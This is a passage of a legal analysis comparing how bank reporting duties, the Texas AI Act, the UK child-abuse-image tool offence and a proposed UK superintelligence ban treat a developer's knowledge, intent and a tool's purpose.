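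Later decisions have mostly reached similar results. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on *Taamneh* to dismiss Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Knowing that some dealers broke the law and continuing to supply them was not enough to make the gun makers liable.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) involved a more specific technology than Twitter's. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance tools that let the Chinese government identify and arrest them. On those allegations, Cisco looks much less like a phone company than Twitter did. The Court ruled six to three that judges may not add new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, without deciding whether Cisco had helped knowingly enough to be liable.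 It also read the Torture Victim Protection Act as excluding people who only aid and abet torture, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains. Foreign victims of a misused AI model would therefore have to sue under some other statute, whatever its developer knew.

### How banks come to know or suspect

Knowledge rules would catch few banks if each bank could remain ignorant of its customers. Governments have therefore added duties that produce the knowledge.

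The US Secretary of State can add a group to the list of designated terrorist organizations if it is foreign, engages in terrorism, and threatens American citizens or national security. The first 30 designations came in 1997. A group has 30 days to challenge its designation in court. Once a group is designated, prosecutors don't have to prove at each trial that it is terrorist, but they still have to show that the defendant knew about the designation or the terrorism.

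Next, a bank has to find out who its customers are, a process banks often call "know your customer". When someone opens an account, an American bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, checks that they are genuine and compares the name with government lists. If the customer is a company, the bank may also have to identify its owners.

The bank then monitors the account with software that compares payments with the customer's normal behaviour and with known patterns, such as many small deposits followed by a transfer to a conflict zone. The software sends an alert to an analyst, who closes the alert or investigates further.

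If the analyst can't explain the payments, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The duty generally applies to transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve crime. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over the report, which removes much of the incentive to avoid learning about wrongdoing that *Taamneh* creates for technology companies. If a bank learns that it holds a terrorist group's money, section 2339B requires it to keep control of the funds and tell the Treasury. A bank that knowingly fails to do so faces a penalty of $50,000 or twice the amount of the funds, whichever is greater.

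Britain holds banks and other regulated businesses to a stricter reporting standard than other businesses. Under section 19 of the Terrorism Act, people in most trades and professions have to report only a belief or suspicion that they actually hold. Section 21A, which covers the regulated sector, also applies to staff who had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence but did not suspect one.

A reporting duty can rest on suspicion alone because being reported is much less serious than being convicted. The duty is also easy to enforce, since an official can check whether a company filed its reports without proving the company's intent. In November 2023 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty to failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other offences. FinCEN found that it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some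 linked to Hamas and ISIS.

### Volume, usefulness and cost

American businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and British ones filed about 860,000 in the year to March 2023. Only a small share concern terrorism, while fraud and money laundering are much more common.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The median institution that kept track heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. Banks would like lighter duties, so the group had a reason to publish a low figure. The measure also misses reports that investigators find in FinCEN's database and use without contacting the bank.

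A 2020 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests otherwise. More than 72% of respondents from six law-enforcement agencies had used reports from banks in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. The figure doesn't show whether they needed those reports, and it includes other kinds of bank reports. Neither survey shows how many attacks the system has prevented, which would be hard for any survey to measure.

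Penalties encourage banks to report too much. A regulator can fine a bank for failing to file a report, but rarely punishes it for filing an unnecessary one. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" and showed with a formal model that raising the fines can make the reports less informative, because investigators cannot pick out the serious ones. The penalties also affect charities. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with their banks, mostly delayed transfers and higher fees. These problems were self-reported, and terrorism law was not the only possible cause. Still, a bank earns little from a charity in Syria and risks a large fine, so it has good reason to turn the charity away.

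An AI company that had to report suspicious users would face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it has 100 million users, 50 of whom are planning attacks, and its software detects 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag 45 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, such as novelists, chemistry students and worried parents. Human reviewers could remove many false alarms, but a company that faced heavy fines for missing an attacker would probably report most of them. Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to borrow the idea, and a British bill to ban superintelligence includes a reporting duty.

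### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to extend customer identification to companies that rent out computing power. The rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain AI training runs (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). According to MeriTalk, the department argued that foreign hackers had used American cloud services for espionage and theft, and that they could easily register temporarily and switch services. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other industries already had similar identification rules.

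The proposal would require a provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. The proposal defined knowledge much as the export rules do, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

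The knowledge requirement would limit the duty less than it does in export control, because the provider has to know only that certain things could happen. Nearly any large model that writes software could help a hacker. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training one would have to report it, even if the customer was a hospital with no interest in hacking. The duty is therefore closer to the report that American banks file on every cash transaction above $10,000, whatever its purpose, than to a suspicious activity report. This should reduce arguments about who suspected what, but it would also make a report weak evidence of danger.

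Wilson Sonsini pointed out that cloud providers would have to decide whether a customer might be training such a model. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and how long they run, but usually can't tell what the customer is training without inspecting private data. According to FedScoop, Microsoft supported customer identification for AI infrastructure, while IBM backed the rule's aims but worried about unintended consequences and the privacy of clients outside the United States.

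The proposal appears never to have become binding. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not finalised in an entry based on a March 2025 copy, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, because the duty to report AI training came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The identification duty rests on a different order, which President Trump signed in January 2021.

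Identifying customers would still help with the export rule of November 2026, which depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered. A provider that had verified the Shanghai retailer's ownership could hardly deny knowing that it was Chinese. But the same documents would not show what a customer planned to do with the finished model. To find out, the provider would need something like the bank's monitoring software, applied to training data, which reveals far more about a customer's business than a list of payments does.

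## Two AI statutes that turn on purpose: Texas and the United Kingdom

Unlike the terrorist financing laws, recent statutes in Texas and the United Kingdom apply purpose tests directly to AI. The main bans in the Texas statute depend on a person's purpose in developing or deploying a system. The British offence depends on what a tool was built to do, so it can apply to someone who only possesses a copy. Neither law targets frontier models, but both raise the question of how to treat a general-purpose system that someone could put to a forbidden use.

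### How Texas moved from risk to intent

State representative Giovanni Capriglione's 2024 draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* was based on risk. It would have applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers of these systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" discrimination. Deployers, the companies that use the systems, would have had to assess each system's impact twice a year.

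Several of the draft's bans depended on what a system did or could do. One banned any system "capable of producing" illegal sexual images, regardless of the developer's intent. Read literally, it would have covered nearly every general image model, because users sometimes get past the filters.

Capriglione filed the bill in December 2024. According to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026), it was modelled on Colorado's AI Act and the EU's, and it failed because industry objected and the Trump administration favoured lighter regulation. Capriglione filed a much narrower bill in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025 (Davis Polk, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the 2024 bill with the Act's main chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025).

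| Subject | 2024 draft | Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans certain techniques that have "the objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Bans developing or deploying a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| Discrimination | Requires reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | Bans developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
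| Illegal sexual images | Bans systems that produce them or are "capable of producing" them | Bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing them or helping to |
| Inferring emotions | Bans it without consent, "regardless of the intended use or purpose" | No ban |
| Who can sue | The attorney general and affected consumers | The attorney general |

The Act still presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but the rewritten chapter doesn't require reasonable care of anyone. In the draft, a company earned this presumption by carrying out its duties.

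Driscoll argues that the Texas Act's intent-based design may help it survive a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that require companies to test for bias or alter truthful outputs. The Texas Act does not require companies to do either.

### Three wordings of intent

The chapter does not define intent. The Texas Penal Code defines it as a "conscious objective or desire", and a court might borrow that definition. If so, knowing that a harm will happen would not be enough to establish intent.

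The ban on manipulation does not cover harm that a company knows about but does not aim for. Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot to keep lonely users talking, and its staff learn that the chatbot has encouraged some of them to hurt themselves. The company was aiming for longer conversations, so it has probably not broken the ban. The words "incite or encourage" narrow the ban further. The chemistry company's founders might escape liability even if they wanted the nerve agents made, because their client had already decided to make them and the model supplied only technical help.

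"With the intent" is easier to satisfy because the forbidden purpose can be one of several. An employer that buys hiring software to save money and also to keep out applicants over 50 has the intent to discriminate. If the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones but nobody wanted that, the unequal result "is not sufficient by itself" under the Act to show intent. It can still support other evidence, such as an email from a manager who was pleased with the result.

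"Sole intent" excludes much more. It appears in the ban on systems for producing illegal sexual images and in another on systems that infringe constitutional rights. Suppose three companies offer image tools in Texas:

- The first sells an app whose only function is to turn photographs of real adults into sexual images without their consent.
- The second sells the same app with an extra feature for trying on swimwear, which it also hopes will attract customers.
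- The third sells a general image model that can produce such pictures if a user defeats its filters.

| Company | "Capable of producing" (2024 draft) | "With the intent" (if the ban used these words) | "Sole intent" (Act in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose app | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| App with a swimwear feature | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| General image model | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |

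The second company escapes by adding a feature, as long as a court believes it really wanted to sell that feature. Even the first company could claim that it also hoped to serve consenting couples, since sexual images that an adult has agreed to may be lawful. It might also claim that its only aim was to make money, though courts usually treat profit as a motive and would probably reject this.

The US Treasury's investment rule uses a similar word, "exclusively," but adds a second test that covers any intended military use. The Texas statute has no second test for sexual images.

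One related ban omits the word "sole". It forbids anyone to "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child. The wording leaves open whether a developer must intend the conversations or only the release of the system. A court would probably require intent for the conversations, because otherwise the ban could cover the maker of any chatbot that a user had tricked into one.

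### Easy to investigate, hard to penalise

The Texas legislature narrowed the bans but widened the attorney general's power to investigate. Under the draft, the attorney general needed reasonable cause to believe that a company had broken the law, and could ask for its risk management policy. Under the Act, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information, after a single complaint through the office's website. The demand can cover a system's purpose and intended use, its training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, and any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation.

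*Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) gives the example of one Texan complaining that a language model censors speech in violation of the First Amendment. Even if the complaint is not sworn or verified, the attorney general could send demands to both the model's developer and the local company that offers it. The claim itself would almost certainly fail, because the First Amendment restricts governments rather than private companies, and no ordinary developer builds a model with the sole intent of violating it.

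The attorney general can act on complaints and on violations found during investigations under other state laws, according to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025).

Before suing a company for breaking the Act, the attorney general must notify it in writing and wait 60 days, up from 30 in the draft. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. A company can therefore usually avoid a suit by stopping a forbidden project, even if it began the project deliberately.

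For companies that do not fix the problem, the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have cured, or for breaking a promise made in its written statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it could not have cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

Most of these figures are about twice those in the draft. The chapter does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether an app with 50,000 Texan users counts as one violation or 50,000. State agencies can add a penalty of up to $100,000 and revoke a professional licence, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further sanctions.

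A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through feedback from others or through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. This defence suits a law about defects better than a law about intent, because a developer usually knows its own purpose without testing. It would make more sense in a large company whose managers learn from a test what one team had been building. The text does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds.

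Skadden treats substantial compliance with a risk framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology as a defence in its own right, as do Ferraro and Saber. But the Act's grammar supports a narrower reading, because the framework appears in a clause about discovering a violation through "an internal review process". A company that follows the framework but discovers no violation may therefore have no defence.

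A developer is not liable just because someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that no one has deployed. Ferraro and Saber describe this as a bar on any action before deployment, but the text bars only penalties. A separate provision lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, and developing a system with a forbidden intent is already a violation. Texas could therefore try to stop a project before release if it learned of the project and the company ignored the 60-day notice, though few members of the public could complain about a system they had never seen.

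### Texas sues OpenAI using an older law

According to Driscoll, the attorney general sued nobody under the Act and collected no penalties in its first six months. The office was busy with other technology cases. In May 2026 alone, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

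The older statute is easier to use. Driscoll notes that it has a lower threshold of proof than the AI Act's intent standard. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that, on the state's reading, the state does not have to show that a consumer relied on a deceptive statement or was harmed by it. A company's public claims are also much easier to find than its private purposes. The attorney general's office had already used this law in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, over its accuracy claims.

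On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the suit as a case under consumer protection laws. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that Paxton's office said ChatGPT had aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI had acted "despite knowing the dangers". The alleged harms closely match those covered by the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But Paxton's office alleged knowledge, and under the Act Texas would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed at suicide or violence, which is far less plausible.

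The suit also seeks remedies well beyond the AI Act's fines. Paxton wants the court to order OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before releasing new models. If the court agreed, a deceptive-trade law would create something close to a licensing system for one frontier developer.

Klibanoff also reports that Texas has taken no action over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people have used to make fake pornography from photographs, including photographs of children. She notes that Musk is funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Whatever Paxton's reasons, the "sole intent" test would make a case over Grok very hard to win, because Grok is a general chatbot with many other uses. The people in the photographs cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

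Enforcement may change. In November 2026 Texans elected a new attorney general and a new governor who had promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The legislature does not meet until 2027, so the new attorney general will at first apply the same intent tests.

### "Objective" or "effect" in the EU AI Act

The phrase that Texas dropped from its draft comes from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability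 or poverty.

Under this test, a regulator can prove a system's effect on people instead of its maker's intent. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the significant harm. If the company behind the companion chatbot built in manipulative techniques to keep users talking, and these led some of them to hurt themselves, Article 5 could apply even though the company wanted only their attention. Purpose still matters somewhat, because "purposefully" describes the manipulation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

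Much of the rest of the EU Act depends on a system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. Officials can therefore establish purpose from the company's own words, and a company that advertises its software for screening job applicants can hardly deny that this was the purpose. But a company can also describe its system narrowly to leave out uses that would bring stricter duties.

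The Act partly deals with this by moving responsibility to whoever changes the purpose. A business that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for that use. Capriglione's draft copied this rule, but the final Texas Act omits it.

### Section 72: a purpose built into the tool

British law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI. Until 2026 it did not prohibit the specialised AI models that offenders use to make these images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates an offence covering these models in England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

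A person commits the offence by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating such images or making them easier to create. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in this way is also an offence. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it covers a file of model weights and a website that runs the model for customers. A person can be convicted even if nobody has created an image, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

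To convict someone of possessing or supplying the tool, prosecutors have to show that the accused did so and what purpose the tool was built for. They do not have to show what the accused planned to do, so the offence can cover a trader who sells such models purely for money, or a collector who has never run one.

Possessors and suppliers have a defence under the Act if they prove that they did not know what the tool was and "did not have cause to suspect" it. This resembles the British test for funding terrorism, except that the accused must prove they had no cause to suspect, normally on the balance of probabilities. A separate defence covers people who received the tool unrequested and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

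Parliament seems to have chosen this burden deliberately, since section 72 omits a provision that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes elsewhere. Under that provision, a person accused of obstructing reports of child abuse need only raise enough evidence of a defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

People who make or adapt a tool cannot use the defence of ignorance, but their liability is not strict, because the prosecution still has to prove that they made or adapted the tool "for use" in creating abuse images. The Act does not specify whether this depends on the maker's own purpose or on what the tool is evidently designed for. The usual presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind favours the maker's own purpose. In most cases the result will be the same under either reading, since a person who trains a model on a large collection of abuse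 images could not plausibly claim another purpose.

If a company commits the offence, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if it was committed with their "consent or connivance". Connivance roughly means knowingly letting wrongdoing continue or deliberately ignoring signs of it. Some other British statutes also punish officers for neglect, but this one does not, so a director who carelessly failed to notice what a team was building would not be personally guilty.

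Internet companies that only store users' files have more protection than other suppliers. They are not guilty if they did not know a file was such a tool when the user uploaded it, and if they removed it promptly once they knew. A site that hosts thousands of models can therefore rely on its actual ignorance, even if it had reason to suspect.

### How the offence treats a general image model

A general image model can produce abuse images if its safeguards fail, but its developer did not make it for that use. English weapons law draws a similar line. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 also uses the phrase "made or adapted for use", but applies it to articles for causing injury. Courts have held that flick knives are made for injury and that ordinary kitchen knives are not, although both can kill. On that approach, a general model falls outside section 72 until someone adapts it, for example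 by training it further on abuse images.

The 1953 Act also covers an ordinary article that its carrier intends to use to injure someone. Section 72 has no equivalent, so a person who downloads an unmodified general model, planning to make abuse images with it, does not commit the possession offence. Police would have to rely on the existing offences for the images themselves, including attempting to make them.

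In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government assures the industry that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce this material. But the factsheet is policy guidance, and the statute has no exemption for developers. It is unclear whether a company would commit the offence if it released an image model without filters, knowing that many of its customers wanted it for abuse images. The company could argue that it made the model for every kind of picture, but a jury might disagree if the company had trained or advertised the model with those customers in mind.

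Parliament used a stricter test for images of adults. Section 99 of the same Act, in force since 29 June 2026, bans making or supplying a tool for use in generating fake intimate images of people. The prosecution must prove only that "a reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think the maker made the tool for that use, whatever the maker actually intended. The maker has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

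Section 99 would cover the second Texan company, because a reasonable person would disregard the swimwear feature. It is less certain to cover a general model, but it gives its developer a clear reason to install good filters. Section 72 has no such defence, probably because an adult can consent to an intimate image, but consent cannot make an abuse image lawful.

The EU has moved towards a similar rule. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add a ban to Article 5 on systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban would apply to systems sold to create such content and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. The second category would cover a careless developer of a general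 model, whom section 72 appears to leave out.

### Authorised testing and the start date

A developer may commit a crime by testing whether its model can produce child abuse images. The UK bill originally let the government authorise tests of image generators. According to a memorandum from UK Parliament, a new clause then replaced that power with a broader one to create defences for authorised testers. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the new power would cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as child abuse material.

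The power does not protect anyone until ministers use it. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised that the Home Secretary would authorise testers under strict conditions and that Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Texas gives its testing defence to any company without prior approval. The British approach makes more sense for material this harmful, because an open defence would give offenders an obvious excuse. But a small developer may have to wait for permission before checking its own model. The Act has separate defences for the communications regulator Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people investigating crime.

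Section 72 was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the official text still marked it as "prospective", with no start date. Most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* take effect on a day that ministers choose by regulation. A first group took effect on 29 June 2026, and lawyers expected more to follow in stages, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Until section 72 takes effect, possessing one of these models is not an offence under it.

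### A developer's purpose or a tool's purpose

| | Texas Act | UK section 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose matters | The person who develops, distributes or deploys the system | Whoever made or adapted the tool |
| Person who only possesses the system | No liability | Liable unless they prove they had no cause to suspect |
| General-purpose model | Largely outside the bans | Probably outside until someone adapts it |
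| Chance to put things right | 60 days before any lawsuit | None |
| Maximum penalty | $200,000 for each violation, or $40,000 a day | Five years in prison |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Passed, but not in force on 25 August 2026 |

The Texas law is civil, so the state does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. That should make it easier to enforce than the British law, but in practice its narrow definitions of intent cancel much of the advantage. The British offence carries a heavier penalty and a higher standard of proof, but investigators can establish a tool's purpose from evidence such as its training data, its name and its advertisements. This works best for narrow tools, such as a model trained on abuse images, which has no innocent explanation. Purpose is harder to establish for a model trained on most of the internet, because it has many possible innocent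 explanations.

Suppose a legislature copied section 72 to cover models "made or adapted for use" in designing nerve agents. The chemistry company's founders would probably be guilty if they had tuned a model to rank compounds by lethality, knowing what their client did, even if they wanted only the fee. If the client had tuned the model and the company had hosted it as a paid service, the negligent version of the company might also be guilty, because the client's odd requests gave it cause for suspicion. The copied offence would probably not apply if the founders had sold the client an ordinary chemistry model, even if they hoped it would help to make weapons, because nobody had made or adapted that model for weapons.

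A ban that used Texas's phrase "with the intent" would have nearly the opposite effect. It would cover founders who developed an ordinary model hoping to arm the client, but not those who knowingly built a specialised one for the money.

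## Bills to ban superintelligence: intention and recklessness as criminal tests

The Texas and British statutes place few restrictions on general-purpose models, but two bills from September 2026 directly target the most capable ones. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Neither bill is law. The British bill's main tests of guilt are intention and recklessness, and its maximum sentence is life in prison. The American sponsors have described what they want to ban without naming any mental state.

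### What the British draft would ban

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote Sobel's bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections. The definition of superintelligence in the version Sobel introduced, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the draft almost word for word. Other clauses may have changed more before he presented the bill on 8 September.

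Under section 3 of the draft, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is based on capability, but it sets no test score and makes no comparison with human intelligence. The system also does not have to act alone. An amendment Sobel had earlier proposed to another bill covered only systems that could "autonomously compromise national security" and met other conditions, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Because the draft leaves out "autonomously", a program that human hackers could use to shut down police computers nationwide might count as a superintelligence, however limited it was in other ways.

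The draft's main offences require different mental states:

| Section | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, or to help develop one | Intention to engage in the activities | Life in prison |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk doing so | Reckless disregard of the risk | Life in prison |
| 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intention | Life in prison |
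| 13 | Breaking official rules on precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse prevents guilt | Fine |
| 14 | Work on automated AI research | Intention | Life in prison |

For the offences that carry a life sentence, a company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and normally destroy them.

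### When building a better hacking agent is enough

Read alone, section 7(1)(a) is a narrow purpose test. It would cover a company that set out to build a system able to overpower the state, which few developers would admit to doing. Section 7(2) makes it far wider. Under that provision, activities designed to help develop a superintelligence include any that are designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill", meaning an ability whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four of these skills in regulations:

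- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as chemical weapons.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", without people meaningfully directing the important steps.

Suppose a London security firm trains an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, and report the weaknesses. The agent picks its own methods and needs no human help. The firm's managers have no interest in superintelligence and think it is decades away. They have still intentionally engaged in an activity designed to improve a listed skill, so on the most natural reading they could go to prison for life. The clients' permission probably makes no difference, because the agent would be just as able to break in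 without it. Under section 7(3), it is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline to other research.

The intent requirement is therefore weaker than the wording suggests. Prosecutors would have to prove that the firm meant to do the training and designed it to make the agent better at breaking in, but not that anyone wanted or expected a superintelligence. In practice, section 7(1)(a) would ban people from deliberately improving four kinds of ability. The firm's lawyers could reply that work on a skill counts only if its purpose is to bring superintelligence closer. English courts often read serious offences narrowly, so this argument might succeed, but that reading would leave section 7(2) with hardly any effect.

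The draft also sets no minimum level of skill. Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert would see a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, so an agent that is still poor after improving could qualify. That definition formally applies only to section 13, so "material" is undefined in the sections that carry a life sentence.

The chemistry company's founders could also be guilty if they trained their model to design nerve agents on its own, regardless of what they knew about their client.

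Some developers would fall outside section 7(1)(a). If a human tester at the London firm directed each important step, the agent would not have the skill independently. A company that trains a general model may be almost certain that the model's hacking ability will improve along with its other abilities. An English jury could treat that near-certainty as intention, but "designed to" suggests a purpose, so prosecutors would more likely rely on recklessness against that company.

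### Recklessness without awareness of the risk

In English criminal law, a person is usually reckless only if they were aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread to the buildings. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed their convictions because the boys had not realised the fire might spread. It overruled an older decision under which people could be reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious risk.

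Section 8 would bring back something close to the older rule. A developer acts with "reckless disregard" if there was a substantial risk that its activities could develop a superintelligence or help someone else to do so, and it either "failed to give due consideration to that risk" or went ahead despite it. The prosecution must also show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have behaved that way. This comparison avoids judging children by adult standards, and it holds a large laboratory to a higher standard than a student. But a developer could still be guilty without having thought about superintelligence, which would be negligence at most under the Model Penal Code. Section 8 also doesn't require a death or exceptionally bad negligence, both of which are required for gross negligence manslaughter, an offence that also carries a life sentence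 in England.

The section also lets prosecutors build much of their case from facts that do not depend on what anyone was thinking:

1. If the developer's activities led to a material improvement in a listed skill, or are "materially connected with" one, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk.
2. If the developer was breaking the official rules on precautions at the time, and the breach is connected with the risk, that is enough to establish reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".
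3. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was, what extra precautions the developer took, and whether it ignored warnings or test results.

Suppose a second London company trains a general coding model. The regulations require it to filter hacking guides out of its training data, but it skips this step to save time. Its tests then show that the model can break into networks that the previous version could not. This improvement establishes a substantial risk, and skipping the filter establishes reckless disregard. The prosecution therefore has a case without any emails about superintelligence, and the company has to answer it with its own evidence.

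If the company had filtered its data properly, the presumption of risk would still apply, but prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The company would have a good defense if it had stopped training when it saw the test results, but would have to explain why if it had continued.

The presumption of risk rests on a weak inference. A model that gets better at hacking may be closer to superintelligence, but that does not mean developing it carried a substantial risk of producing a system able to overpower the state. The inference is especially weak because even a poor agent's progress can count. The draft does not specify whether a developer can rebut the presumption, but a court would probably allow it, since people have a right to be presumed innocent.

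A court can disregard precautions designed to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so a developer could not rely on its safety research on keeping such a system obedient.

### Automated AI research

Section 14 creates a separate offence of intentionally engaging in an "accelerant", a research objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if achieved. The Home Secretary would have to list as an accelerant the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". Such work includes designing and testing new models, running experiments and designing AI chips. Again, the developer does not need to want a superintelligence. Prosecutors also do not have to show that any skill improved, because the offence forbids pursuing the objective itself.

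A system has material autonomy if it sets or influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore use AI agents heavily as long as a researcher approved each stage in advance. Section 5 disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the listed skills. The definition of material autonomy has no such exclusion, so a researcher who approved plans without reading them might keep the laboratory within the law.

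### Employees, cloud providers and self-reporting

The draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence as guilty of that offence. Section 22 names no mental state for this. Instead, it gives individuals a defence if they can show three things at once:

- they had no intention of taking part in activities that might contribute to an offence
- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so
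- they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

Suppose a manager at the coding company tells a data engineer that the hacking guides are gone and has forged the records so well that no check would reveal the truth. The engineer meant no harm and could not have known. But an engineer who never looked at the records would have no defence, because they had not taken all reasonable steps. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, on child abuse image tools, is less strict on suppliers, who do not have to prove that they took any steps.

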